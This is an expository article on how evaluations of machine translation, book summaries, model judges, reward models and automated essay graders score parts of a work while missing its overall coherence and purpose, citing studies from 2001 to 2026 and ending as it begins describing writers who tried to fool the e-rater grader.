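# Evaluations That Reward Plausible Parts and Miss the Purpose of the Whole Work

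## How a work can be good in its parts and fail as a whole

Evaluating a language model or other generative system means giving a score or a verdict on what it produces. For most scores, an evaluator marks small parts of the work, such as a sentence, a passage, a test case or a single screen, and someone adds up the marks. The people who use the finished work care about the whole, such as whether a summary conveys the book or whether a program still works after next month's change. The two judgments usually agree, but when they don't, a developer can raise the scores for months without giving users anything better. Researchers have found such disagreements in book summaries, essays, stories, software and interface designs. Machine translation is the clearest example, because the same people judged the same systems both ways.

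### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its Chinese-English system had reached parity with professional translators on news articles. Bilingual crowd workers had scored sentences one at a time from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the average scores for human and machine sentences, and it found no such difference. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) took translations from the team's public release and changed how people judged them.

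They sampled 55 articles, averaging about eight sentences each, and two sets of 120 sentences, all from text originally written in Chinese. The raters were professional translators with at least three years' experience. They compared the human and machine translations of each item and picked the better one or called a tie. Four raters saw the Chinese as well as the English and judged adequacy, which is how well the English expresses the meaning of the Chinese. Four others saw only the English and judged fluency. Every rater judged both whole articles and isolated sentences. To catch careless work, the researchers included items with most of the words in one version scrambled, and raters missed only 1 of 40 such documents and 5 of 128 sentences.

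| What raters compared | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations on adequacy when they judged single sentences (p = 0.244), but they significantly preferred the human translations when they judged whole articles (p < 0.05). On fluency, they preferred the human translations in both conditions, and the main change with whole articles was that some votes for the machine became ties.

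One six-sentence article about a new app shows where the difference came from. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence of the machine translation cannot tell that the name changes in the next.

The study is small, and each sentence-level row rests on only two raters, because the researchers dropped ratings from people who had already seen the article a sentence came from. A change of raters doesn't explain the shift in adequacy, since the same two raters favored the machine by 103 to 86 on sentences and the human by 49 to 36 on documents. The fluency shift is less certain, because the human share without ties rises only from 62 to 69 percent, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The machine system also translated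 each sentence without access to the others, so the size of the gap partly reflects the technology of 2018. A newer system that reads the whole article might translate the app's name consistently.

### Document context in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators followed the advice about context. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly competition. In 2025, its organizers supplied source texts as whole documents of several paragraphs and had professionals annotate the output, as Kocmi reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). The plan for this year's edition (WMT, 2026) called for document-level test sets throughout and for human evaluators to see the document as they judged.

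However, the annotators still score segments, meaning sentences or short paragraphs. Under Error Span Annotation, the protocol now in common use, an annotator marks faulty stretches of text, labels each one major or minor, and gives every segment a score from 0 to 100. The document's score is the average of its segment scores. Annotators can see the surrounding text on the screen, and the protocol relies on them to take it into account when scoring each segment.

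In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether document-level evaluation can distinguish a coherent translation from one assembled from several translators' work. They used English news, social media posts and fiction that nine systems and one human had translated into Korean. In the coherent condition, a single translator produced the whole document. In the mixed condition, the source text stayed in order, but each segment's translation was drawn at random from the ten translators. Korean marks politeness on the verb that ends each sentence, which makes the switches between translators noticeable. One mixed passage goes from plain to formal-polite to informal-polite within three sentences, though nothing in the English calls for the changes.

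Ten professional translators made 18,420 annotations without knowing that some documents were composites. Coherent documents averaged 86.11 points, composite documents 86.93, and segments shown alone 85.56. These differences are all well within the three-point limit that the researchers had set in advance for calling scores equivalent. Annotators marked 2.31 errors per segment in coherent documents and 2.37 in composite ones, and the errors were not concentrated where the pieces were joined. Each of the 14 automatic metrics, including eight built or adapted for whole documents, ranked the translation systems in the same order on coherent and composite documents.

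To test whether the mixing was too subtle to notice, Kim and colleagues showed three readers 102 pairs of matched passages and asked which passage in each pair read as the work of one consistent translator. The readers chose the coherent passage in 87.3 percent of pairs. The researchers conclude that people can perceive the difference, but the protocol gives them no way to record it.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. The three readers were researchers in the field who were asked directly about consistency, while the ten annotators were different people doing a different task. Perhaps the annotators noticed the inconsistencies and thought them minor, although their guidelines did ask them to consider consistency and formality. Some indirect evidence suggests that they used the context, since scores for isolated segments predicted 52 percent of the variation in scores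 for mixed documents but only 20 percent for coherent ones. The study also covers only one language pair, one protocol and one way of breaking a document's coherence. Within those limits, it separates how much text a person can see from how much they must judge, which the 2018 experiment had changed together. Läubli and colleagues found a difference in that experiment when they asked for one verdict per article, but this study found none when it showed people the article and collected a verdict per segment.

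### Terms

An artifact is a finished work handed to someone for use, such as a summary, a story, a program or an interface design. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that build such works, similarly defines it as an "intentionally produced, purpose-directed deliverable". Its example is a scientific poster, which has to be faithful to the paper, fit on the page and convey the point to someone walking past. Each requirement needs its own evidence, and an attractive image doesn't show that the poster meets any of them.

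Intent is what the person who asked for the artifact, or must use it, understands it to be for. It includes anything left out of the request. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract before signing it wants to know about the unusual clause on page nine, even if they didn't ask about unusual clauses.

Local quality is how good a part looks when an evaluator judges it alone or with only its near surroundings. Global coherence means that the parts fit together as one work from start to end. Barbosa and Campelo, in *LLMs as Tools for Evaluating Textual Coherence*, describe local coherence as the logical connection between adjacent sentences and paragraphs, and global coherence as the unity of the whole text. They distinguish both from cohesion, the grammatical and verbal ties (pronouns, conjunctions, repeated words) between sentences. A text can have many of these ties without being coherent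 as a whole.

Work has surface plausibility when it looks like good work, with features such as fluent prose, a polished layout, or a row of passed checks. People rely on surface plausibility because good work generally has it, but work that fails to do what was intended can have it too. The unit of judgment is the portion of a work that a rater or metric scores at one time, which in the translation studies was sometimes a sentence and sometimes an article.

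A work whose parts all look good can fail in two ways. The parts may not fit together, as when an article changes the name of the app it describes within six sentences. Or they may fit together well but serve the wrong purpose, as when a person asks for a decision and receives a well-organized history. A careful reader can find the changed name from the text alone. The reader also needs the request, and often some knowledge of the situation behind it, to find a misread purpose, so an evaluator who checks only for coherence will pass the history.

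### What an average of part scores leaves out

Suppose a work has n parts, x_1 to x_n, and an evaluator gives each part a score q(x_i) without reference to the others. The usual overall score is the average:

S = (1/n) Σ q(x_i)

S is a sum, so it does not change when someone reorders the parts. A detective story with its chapters shuffled gets the same score as the original. S also stays the same when someone swaps a part for an equally good part of another work, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues did to their documents.

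The obvious fix is to let the evaluator also read the k parts before the one it is judging, but this makes the evaluation sensitive to order only at short range. The evaluator will miss a contradiction between two parts more than k places apart because it never sees both at once. It can also miss large rearrangements. If the two halves of a 100-sentence text are swapped, 98 of the 99 pairs of neighboring sentences stay the same, so an evaluator that scores those pairs sees only one new pair.

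In an invented example, the director of a group of clinics asks an analyst whether to renew the lease on Harbor Street, which runs out in June, or move. The analyst replies with a ten-paragraph memo covering the history of the site, patient numbers, the terms of the lease, rents nearby, parking, a staff survey, two alternative buildings, the cost of moving, licensing rules and the importance of weighing all these factors carefully. Each paragraph is accurate and clear, and a rater who reads them one at a time gives each 4.5 out of 5. But the analyst never recommends renewing or moving, so the director is no closer to a decision.

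No single paragraph is at fault. The paragraph on parking covers parking well, and it would be odd to mark it down for failing to settle the lease. Reading the paragraphs in context doesn't reveal the problem either, since they follow on sensibly and don't contradict each other. Even adding an eleventh score for "answers the question", with the lowest mark of 1, only brings the average down to 4.18, which still suggests a good memo. The evaluation has to treat answering the question as more than one item among many, for instance as a condition that the memo must meet before anything else counts.

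The memo could recommend moving and still contradict itself. Its second paragraph might put the cost of the move at $300,000 and its ninth at $480,000. An evaluator must read back at least seven paragraphs to catch the contradiction, so one who reads back only three will miss it. Even if the evaluator catches it and lowers the ninth paragraph's score to 1, the average falls only from 4.5 to 4.15, although the recommendation may depend entirely on which figure is right.

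Some automatic scorers include the whole text for this reason. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoUDA*, trained a small model to tell coherent passages from damaged ones, and combined two of its outputs:

Score = (1 − λ) · S_g + λ · S_l

Here S_g is the model's score for the complete text, S_l is the average of its scores for each pair of neighboring sentences, and λ, set to 0.5, is the balance between them. On news summaries, the scorer's rank correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.60, against 0.58 for a scorer built on the much larger GPT-4. So a whole-text term is feasible. But the training passages were only two to five sentences long, so "global" is too strong a word for books or long reports. The scorer also receives only the text, not the director's question, so it cannot distinguish a memo that answers the question from an equally coherent one that does not.

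### Evaluators, agreement and rewards

Research on finished works uses four main kinds of evaluator. One is the reference-based metric, an automatic score for how closely an output resembles an example that a person made. The best known in translation, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share, and it can give the worse document the better score. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-Tuned LLMs Succeed in Document-Level MT Without Fine-Tuning*, had language models translate documents either in one pass or in pieces of up to three sentences, which the researchers then joined. In an article about a tea fair in Hunan province, the joined version called a local tea "Lake South Red Tea", a character-by-character reading of "Hunan", while the one-pass version wrote "Hunan" throughout. BLEU scored the joined version almost 12 points higher. The human examples in that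 test were themselves sentence translations joined end to end, which may favor output made the same way and partly explain the result. *Unlocking Structure Measuring* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that ROUGE and BERTScore, two metrics common in work on summaries, are also insensitive to coherence.

A rater is a person whom researchers pay or ask to judge outputs. A model judge is a language model, or a model that also reads images, that does the same job. Either may use a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry different weights. Model judges now do much of the routine work. *North Small Translate* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score a translation model's output because older learned metrics no longer tracked human judgment well. The final score averaged one score for adequacy and one for fluency, so consistency across a document could count only to the extent that the judge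 included it in one of those. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), Lavie reported that large language models did well at judging whole translation systems in the 2025 competition for automatic evaluators, but reference-based metrics beat them on individual segments.

An executable test is code that runs a program and checks whether it behaves as expected. It gives the same result every time, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But it covers only the behavior its author thought to check, so a program can pass every test and still do something unwelcome.

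Raters differ, and researchers measure how much with agreement statistics, which discount the matches that luck alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, for pairs of raters, is

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is how often two raters agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. In the 2018 experiment, raters comparing whole documents for adequacy gave the same label 49 percent of the time. With three labels and those preferences, chance alone yields a little over 41 percent, so κ comes to only 0.13. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to numerical scales. On both measures 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. High agreement shows that raters are applying the same standard, which may still be the wrong one. Ten raters who each read the clinic memo a paragraph at a time could agree perfectly on 4.5.

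People still score parts mainly because it costs less. Läubli and colleagues point out that collecting the same number of judgments on documents as on sentences multiplies the cost by the length of the documents, or about eight times for their news articles. Part scores are also easier to repeat, since an automatic metric can run over thousands of segments after every change to a system. Raters also find it easier to agree on parts. Kim and colleagues recount that early attempts to have people score entire translated documents produced low agreement, after which the field went back to scoring segments, with the document shown alongside as context.

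The last reason may be weaker than it sounds. In the Korean study, alpha stayed below 0.25 for the ordinary scores in every condition, and it was no higher for segment scores than for the rest. When readers were asked which of two passages came from a single translator, alpha was 0.73. The mixed passages were unusually rough, so that figure overstates how well the method works. Still, it suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from asking people to rate a whole document on a 100-point scale, and that a narrower question about the whole can produce more consistent answers.

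Scores also serve to train models, and then the unit of judgment has a further effect. A reward signal is the number that training pushes a model to increase. It can come directly from a metric or a test. Where only people can judge, asking them about every output would take too long, so developers collect a limited set of human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. In the common method the reward model assigns each output a number r, and training adjusts those numbers until

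1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

matches the probability that a person prefers output A to output B. Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that about 73 percent of people would choose A. The formula works equally well for two sentences or two novels, so the choice falls to whoever sets up the comparisons. If the raters compared passages, the reward model predicts approval of passages, however long the works that the trained model goes on to write.

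## Book summaries whose sentences were shuffled

A summary of a novel should let someone who hasn't read the book follow what happens and why. It can include every important event and still fail at this, for instance by describing a trial before saying who the defendant is. Yet researchers have scored summaries of long works mainly by how closely their words match a human-written summary. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) shuffled the sentences of machine-written book summaries and scored them again to test whether such scores fall when a summary stops making sense as a story.

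### What ROUGE and BERTScore measure

ROUGE is a family of reference-based metrics. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced it because human judgments took too long to collect. Even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the field's yearly competition would have needed more than 3,000 hours of work. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the human summary that the machine summary also contains) / (all n-grams of the human summary)

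ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the human summary. Researchers now usually combine these figures with the share of the machine summary that matches, and multiply the result by 100.

If a human summary reads "Anna loses her job. She sells the house," an identical machine summary scores 1 on all three metrics. Swapping the machine summary's sentences gives "She sells the house. Anna loses her job." The reader no longer knows who "she" is and will probably think the sale came first.

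| | Original order | Sentences swapped |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L | 8/8 = 1.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

ROUGE-1 stays the same because all eight words are still there. ROUGE-2 loses only the pair "job she", which spanned the two sentences. ROUGE-L falls by half, since a common sequence can now include either sentence but not both. Lin also defined a version of ROUGE-L for longer summaries, which compares each human sentence with every machine sentence and pools the matches. The swapped text scores 1 again on that version, because sentence order doesn't affect it.

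Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, wanted a metric that gives credit for paraphrase. Their example is the sentence "people like foreign cars", which word-matching metrics rate as closer to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text:

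R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here the x_i are the vectors of the human summary, the y_j are those of the machine summary, and each product is at most 1. The metric pairs each word with its best match anywhere in the other summary, so word order matters only because a word's vector depends somewhat on the words around it.

Earlier studies supported both metrics but didn't test whether they measure coherence. Lin compared ROUGE with judges' estimates of how much of a human summary's content a machine summary covered, and found correlations as high as 0.99 for 100-word summaries of single documents. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions. Book summaries are harder to evaluate than any of these texts because they have to hold together over dozens of sentences.

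### Damaged summaries that kept their scores

Goyal and colleagues used summaries from a model that OpenAI had built on GPT-3 and trained one passage at a time. The summaries averaged about 35 sentences. The researchers damaged them by putting the sentences in random order, repeating a random half of them, or keeping only the names plus 200 common word pairs such as "of the" and "that he". For comparison, they also scored a second human-written summary of each book.

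| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, as written | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 | .51 |
| Sentences shuffled | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 | .51 |
| Half the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 | .49 |
| Names and common word pairs | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 | .26 |
| Second summary, written by a person | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | .53 |

Shuffling sentences cannot change ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words regardless of order. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, could have changed, but a 35-sentence summary has only 34 word pairs that span two sentences, out of 500 or more. Few of those 34 would have matched the human summary anyway. Repeating sentences raised ROUGE-1 most of the way to the human level, presumably because the extra words gave more chances to match. The list of names and word pairs slightly outscored the real summaries on ROUGE-1, even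 though it contained no sentences. BERTScore fell by half on the list, so it was sensitive to the loss of sentences but not to the loss of their order.

ROUGE-L fell by 1.5 points when Goyal and colleagues shuffled the sentences, more than the 0.8-point gap between machine and human summaries on the same metric. Their conclusion that shuffling and repetition do not hurt these metrics is therefore too strong for ROUGE-L. The drop also implies that they used the version of ROUGE-L that treats a summary as one long sequence, since shuffling would not have changed the pooled version's score.

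The machine summaries were also fairly easy to shuffle without harm because they had little order to begin with. Goyal and colleagues describe them as reading like events stapled together. Shuffling the human-written summaries would have been a harder test. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Locality in Abstractive Text Summarization*, ran a similar test on the abstracts of scientific papers, using a measure of semantic coherence instead of ROUGE. Shuffling lowered the score from 0.980 to 0.954, so a measure of coherence can detect shuffling, though the drop was small.

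Researchers still test evaluators by damaging text, but with better controls. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) applies nine kinds of damage, including shuffled sentences, contradictions and reversed causes, and compares each with a harmless rewrite. Harmless rewording also changes a metric's score, so a drop after shuffling means little if paraphrasing causes the same drop. *BabelJudge* (2026) applies the idea to model judges, shuffling sentences to see whether a judge detects the lost coherence and padding answers with repeated sentences to see whether it mistakes length for quality.

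### One overall rating or many marked errors

People can judge a summary as a story, which word counts can't do, but they may not agree on how coherent a long summary is. Goyal and colleagues had three experienced crowd workers rate the coherence of 100 machine-written book summaries from 1 to 5, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.19. In *SummEval* (Fabbri and Kryściński, 2020), crowd workers rating news summaries reached 0.48, and experts reached 0.41 in their first round. Those news summaries were about three sentences long, while the book summaries ran to more than 500 words. Two people may both notice that a long summary starts well and becomes incoherent later, yet disagree about whether it deserves a 2 or a 4.

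The researchers then tried a different procedure. They divided each summary into segments of two to four sentences and showed them to workers in order, with all the preceding text in view. The workers highlighted faulty words or sentences and chose a type for each error. Four types concerned coherence:

- a new character whom the summary doesn't introduce
- a reference to an event or object that the reader hasn't heard of
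- an abrupt change of scene
- a contradiction of something earlier

Another three types covered language: repetition, bad grammar or nonsense, and pronouns with no clear referent.

A summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* shows what the workers were looking for. It says that Miss Manette learns her father is in Paris, and then continues, "In court, Mr. Darnay is accused of treason." The reader doesn't know who Darnay is or what happened to Miss Manette. A human-written summary of the same part explains that Darnay is a young Frenchman, that five years have passed, and that the Manettes are reluctant witnesses at his trial.

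Eleven workers marked errors in 150 book and film summaries, with three workers on each. Their agreement on whether a segment contained any coherence error had an alpha of 0.69, compared with 0.90 for the three researchers, who annotated ten summaries. The workers' agreement on the exact words at fault varied widely by type of error. It was 0.69 for characters without an introduction, 0.30 for abrupt scene changes and only 0.10 for missing references, because readers differ on whether a summary needs to explain details such as how a character came to own a farm.

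Workers therefore agreed far more when they judged a small unit with full context than when they gave one overall score, but the jump from 0.19 to 0.69 exaggerates the benefit. The 0.69 is for yes-or-no answers, while the 0.19 is for a five-point scale. The workers who marked errors had also passed a qualification task and received individual feedback. When Goyal and colleagues converted the news ratings to yes or no, agreement was 0.49, which is a fairer comparison because a news summary is about as long as one segment. They did not ask trained workers for a single yes or no on a whole book summary, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the smaller unit.

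Some of it probably came from asking about specific errors. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), Huang, Cui and colleagues had annotators mark errors in short news summaries by type and by the part of the sentence affected. A fixed table then set the severity. Scores from different annotators had a correlation of 0.86 over 20 documents, even though nobody had divided a long text into pieces.

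The wording of the question may also explain why this procedure caught problems that the Korean translation study missed, even though annotators in both studies could see text beyond the segment they were judging. The translators mainly judged the quality of each segment's translation. Goyal and colleagues gave their workers error types that require looking back, since nobody can tell whether a character is new without knowing who has already appeared.

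Goyal and colleagues compared the number of errors each worker marked in a summary with that worker's overall rating of it. Summaries with more language errors tended to get lower ratings (r = −0.34), as did those with more coherence errors (r = −0.26). Abrupt scene changes had almost no relation to the ratings, although they are among the clearest differences between the machine summaries and human ones. The researchers infer that people focus on grammar when they rate coherence.

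Language errors account for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation) and coherence errors for about 7 percent, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. The individual error types also weaken the inference, since missing references (−0.29) correlated with ratings slightly more strongly than bad grammar did (−0.25). The data do support the conclusion that an overall rating is a weak indicator of either kind of error.

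Goyal and colleagues also used the marked errors to test how well artificial damage stands in for real mistakes. They trained one error detector on human-written summaries in which they had replaced the next sentence with a later one, a second on summaries from which they had removed a character's first mention, and a third on the errors that workers had marked. With each detector set so that 70 percent of the sentences it flagged contained a real error, the first caught 27 percent of the faulty sentences, the second 43 percent and the third 73 percent. A metric that passes a shuffling test may therefore miss most of the incoherence that models produce.

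The workers saw only the summary, so these results can't show whether it conveys what the book is about. A summary of a murder mystery could introduce every character, follow the detective from one interview to the next and never name the murderer. Each segment would follow from the one before, so a worker might find nothing to mark. A worker would also have no reason to object to a coherent summary of the wrong book. Goyal and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they decline to turn their error counts into a metric because, they argue, how serious an error is depends on what the summary is for.

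### Coherent summaries with parts of the book missing

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, applied this kind of error marking to GPT-4. Famous novels were unsuitable, because the model had probably seen summaries of them in training. The researchers bought 100 recent books instead, with an average length of 190,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4 could then read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so they tried two ways of building a summary from pieces:

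- In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each piece of the book separately, merges neighboring summaries, and goes on merging the results until one summary is left.
- In incremental updating, the model reads the pieces in order and revises a single running summary, which it compresses whenever it grows too long.

Four experienced proofreaders read the finished summaries without the books. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types.

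| Error type | What confuses the reader | Updating, per 100 sentences | Merging, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | An unexplained person, object or place | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event with key details missing | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A missing reason or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | A sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
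| Salience | A detail that adds nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | A contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Bad grammar or ambiguous wording | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Updating caused more trouble than merging, probably because the model has to do more at once. At every step it must decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the whole summary. Chang and colleagues had expected merging to be worse, because it has the model summarize late chapters without knowing what came before.

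They then had GPT-4 do the proofreaders' job. For each sentence, the model judge received definitions and examples of the eight error types, the full summary and the sentence in question. It either reported no confusion or asked a question and named the type of error. The metric, also called BooookScore, is

BooookScore = 100 × (sentences with no reported confusion) / (all sentences)

When the proofreaders reviewed the marks, they accepted 78.2 percent of GPT-4's and 79.7 percent of one another's. Scores based on GPT-4's marks were 82.4 for updating and 90.8 for merging, close to the 82.1 and 89.4 based on human marks. These checks give little evidence of how many errors the judge missed, since only one proofreader had marked each summary. The researchers also had GPT-4 mark a whole summary in one pass, but it raised too many trivial questions and matched human judgment poorly. So their judge,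 like the crowd workers, did better on small units with the full text available.

The proofreaders also compared 100 pairs of summaries, one built by each method. They preferred merging for structure (59 to 35) and logic (53 to 38), and updating for detail (83 to 11). Overall, they chose merging 54 times and updating 44 times, with two ties, a split that chance could easily produce. Merging had at most a slight advantage, even though its summaries had fewer than half as many marked errors. Some proofreaders were willing to accept a more confusing summary if it included more of the story.

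Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning* follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Claude 2, which could read 88,000 tokens at a time, left the entire story of the first generation out of its summary and concentrated on the end. In that configuration, its summaries averaged more than 90 on BooookScore with either method, among the best results in the study. The score is a proportion of the sentences in a summary, so leaving out the first generation doesn't lower it as long as the remaining text doesn't refer back to that generation.

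### Summaries of whole novels in 2025 and 2026

Models can now read most novels in one go. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. It matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes, which shows how much of the summary covers each part of the book. This tests for the kind of omission found in *A History of Burning* much more directly than a search for confusing sentences does.

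The larger models covered about as many chapters as people did. Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22 percent of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped 24 percent and GPT 5.4's skipped 17 percent. The other seven models skipped between 29 and 45 percent. Those figures include summaries that the models wrote from the title and author alone, which skipped more chapters than summaries written from the full text.

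The models also gave more space to endings than Wikipedia did. On a scale from 0 at the start of a book to 1 at its end, the summary sentences described an average position of 0.54 for Wikipedia and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is about one chapter in a novel of 32 chapters, the average length in the study. It was larger when the models had the full text, so incomplete memory of the books doesn't fully explain it.

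The tilt may not be a fault. Wikipedia's summaries don't necessarily have the right proportions, and someone who wants to know how a story turns out may prefer a longer ending. The matches may also contain errors, because a language model matched the sentences to chapters, and its F1 score (which combines missed and false matches) was 80 out of 100 against human annotators on four novels. Even a correctly matched sentence can leave out what matters in the chapter.

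Hicke and colleagues also give a new reason to distrust word overlap. GPT 5.4's summaries averaged 4.58 out of 100 on BLEU, the translation metric, when compared with the Wikipedia summary of the same novel. Pairs of human summaries of different novels averaged 1.23, so a summary of the right book scored only about three points higher than a summary of the wrong one.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) describes model judges as standard tools for assessing generated text. They can score a summary without comparing it with a human-written one, and their instructions determine what they check. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics from the full text and from memory. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. Summaries from the full text usually won, but those from memory won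 most comparisons for *Ulysses* and some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The researchers read samples for the books with unusual results and broadly agreed with the judges. They also found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete.

Completeness is closer to the purpose of a plot summary than word overlap is. But the judges compared the two summaries without the book, and the instructions rewarded events and characters that the other summary lacked. An invented episode could therefore count in a summary's favor unless the judge remembered the novel well enough to spot it.

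Other evaluations check for that. The judge in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) compares each sentence of a summary with an excerpt from the novel and looks for wrong names, wrong relationships and unsupported claims. *LongNovel* (2026) starts from human summaries of individual chapters or passages and provides material for testing whether systems can detect such inventions. For its Chinese books, one annotator drafted each summary and two others revised it. Checking each sentence could catch another of Claude 2's mistakes with *A History of Burning*, naming the wrong woman as a character's mother, but it would not catch the missing generation, because the summary has no sentence about it to check.

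Single overall ratings are also still in use. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how rewording the instructions affects model judges, includes a task that asks only for a coherence score from 1 to 5. The instructions sensibly require a summary to be more than "a heap of related information", but the score doesn't show where a summary falls short. It is also unclear how far to trust model judges on other qualities. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges matched people at identifying faithful summaries in some studies, while other studies found no significant relationship between model and human judgments. Human judgments of long summaries are hard to reproduce too, so researchers lack a firm standard for checking the models.

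Rating each quality separately at least shows which qualities a developer gives up to improve others. In *NexusSum* (2025), experts scored summaries of Korean television dramas produced by three methods: a single request to a model, a group of model agents working in stages, and the same group with an added step to improve readability.

| Method | Key events | Flow | Factuality | Readability | Average length |
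|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 3.5 | 2.83 | 3.5 | 4.17 | 219 |
| Agents | 4.17 | 3.34 | 4 | 2.17 | 609 |
| Agents with readability step | 4.17 | 3 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 234 |

The agents' summaries covered more of the plot than those from a single request, but they were nearly three times as long and much harder to read. The four ratings average 3.50 for the single request and 3.42 for the agents, which obscures these differences. Someone deciding whether to watch the series might well prefer the single-request summary, while a scriptwriter checking the plot might prefer the agents' version.

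## Nonsense essays that automated graders scored highly

Automated essay graders measure features of an essay, such as its rate of grammatical errors, and use them to predict the score a human reader would give. They don't compare the essay with a human-written example, as ROUGE and BERTScore do, because two good answers to the same exam question can have little in common. They predict scores well for ordinary student essays, but they have also given top marks to meaningless text.

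### How e-rater predicts a human score

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used a grader called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features:

- Four features are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style.
- Organization depends on how many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay the program finds, including a thesis, three main points with support, and a conclusion.
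- Development is the average length of those parts.
- Two features measure how rare the words are and how many letters they have.
- Two more compare the essay's words with those in earlier essays on the same question, grouped by the scores that people gave them.

The program combines the features in a weighted sum:

S = a + b Σ w_k z_k

Here z_k is how far the essay is above or below the average on feature k, in standard deviations, and w_k is that feature's weight. The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. Developers can set the weights by judgment or by regression, which finds the values that best predict the human scores of a set of sample essays. With regression, organization and development generally had the largest weights. The two features that depend on the essay's topic together made up only 15 percent of the total weight on average.

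The formula doesn't measure whether supporting points actually support the thesis. Shuffling the paragraphs would leave the error rates, vocabulary and word lengths unchanged.

The formula still predicts human scores well, because students who argue well in a timed exam also tend to write more, make fewer errors and know more words. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a study of essays on 113 GRE questions that ask for a position on an issue. E-rater's scores correlated at 0.79 with one human rater's scores, compared with 0.74 for a second human rater's. A formula can match the first rater's scores more closely than a second person does because it doesn't have that person's inconsistencies.

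Attali and Burstein warn against relying on such figures, because a grader that only counts words can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, even though it is clearly not valid. A better check uses evidence from outside the exam. In another study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, trained raters graded coursework samples from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. Those grades correlated 0.31 with one human reader's scores on the exam essays and 0.24 with e-rater's. E-rater was therefore measuring some real writing ability, though less than a single human reader did.

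### Writers who knew how the grader worked

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested whether writers could fool the automated grader e-rater. They gave 27 writers a description of e-rater, including the cue words it detected, and asked for essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. The writers included students, professors in linguistics departments and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. Two trained readers also scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6. The readers knew the general aim of the study but not what each writer had intended.

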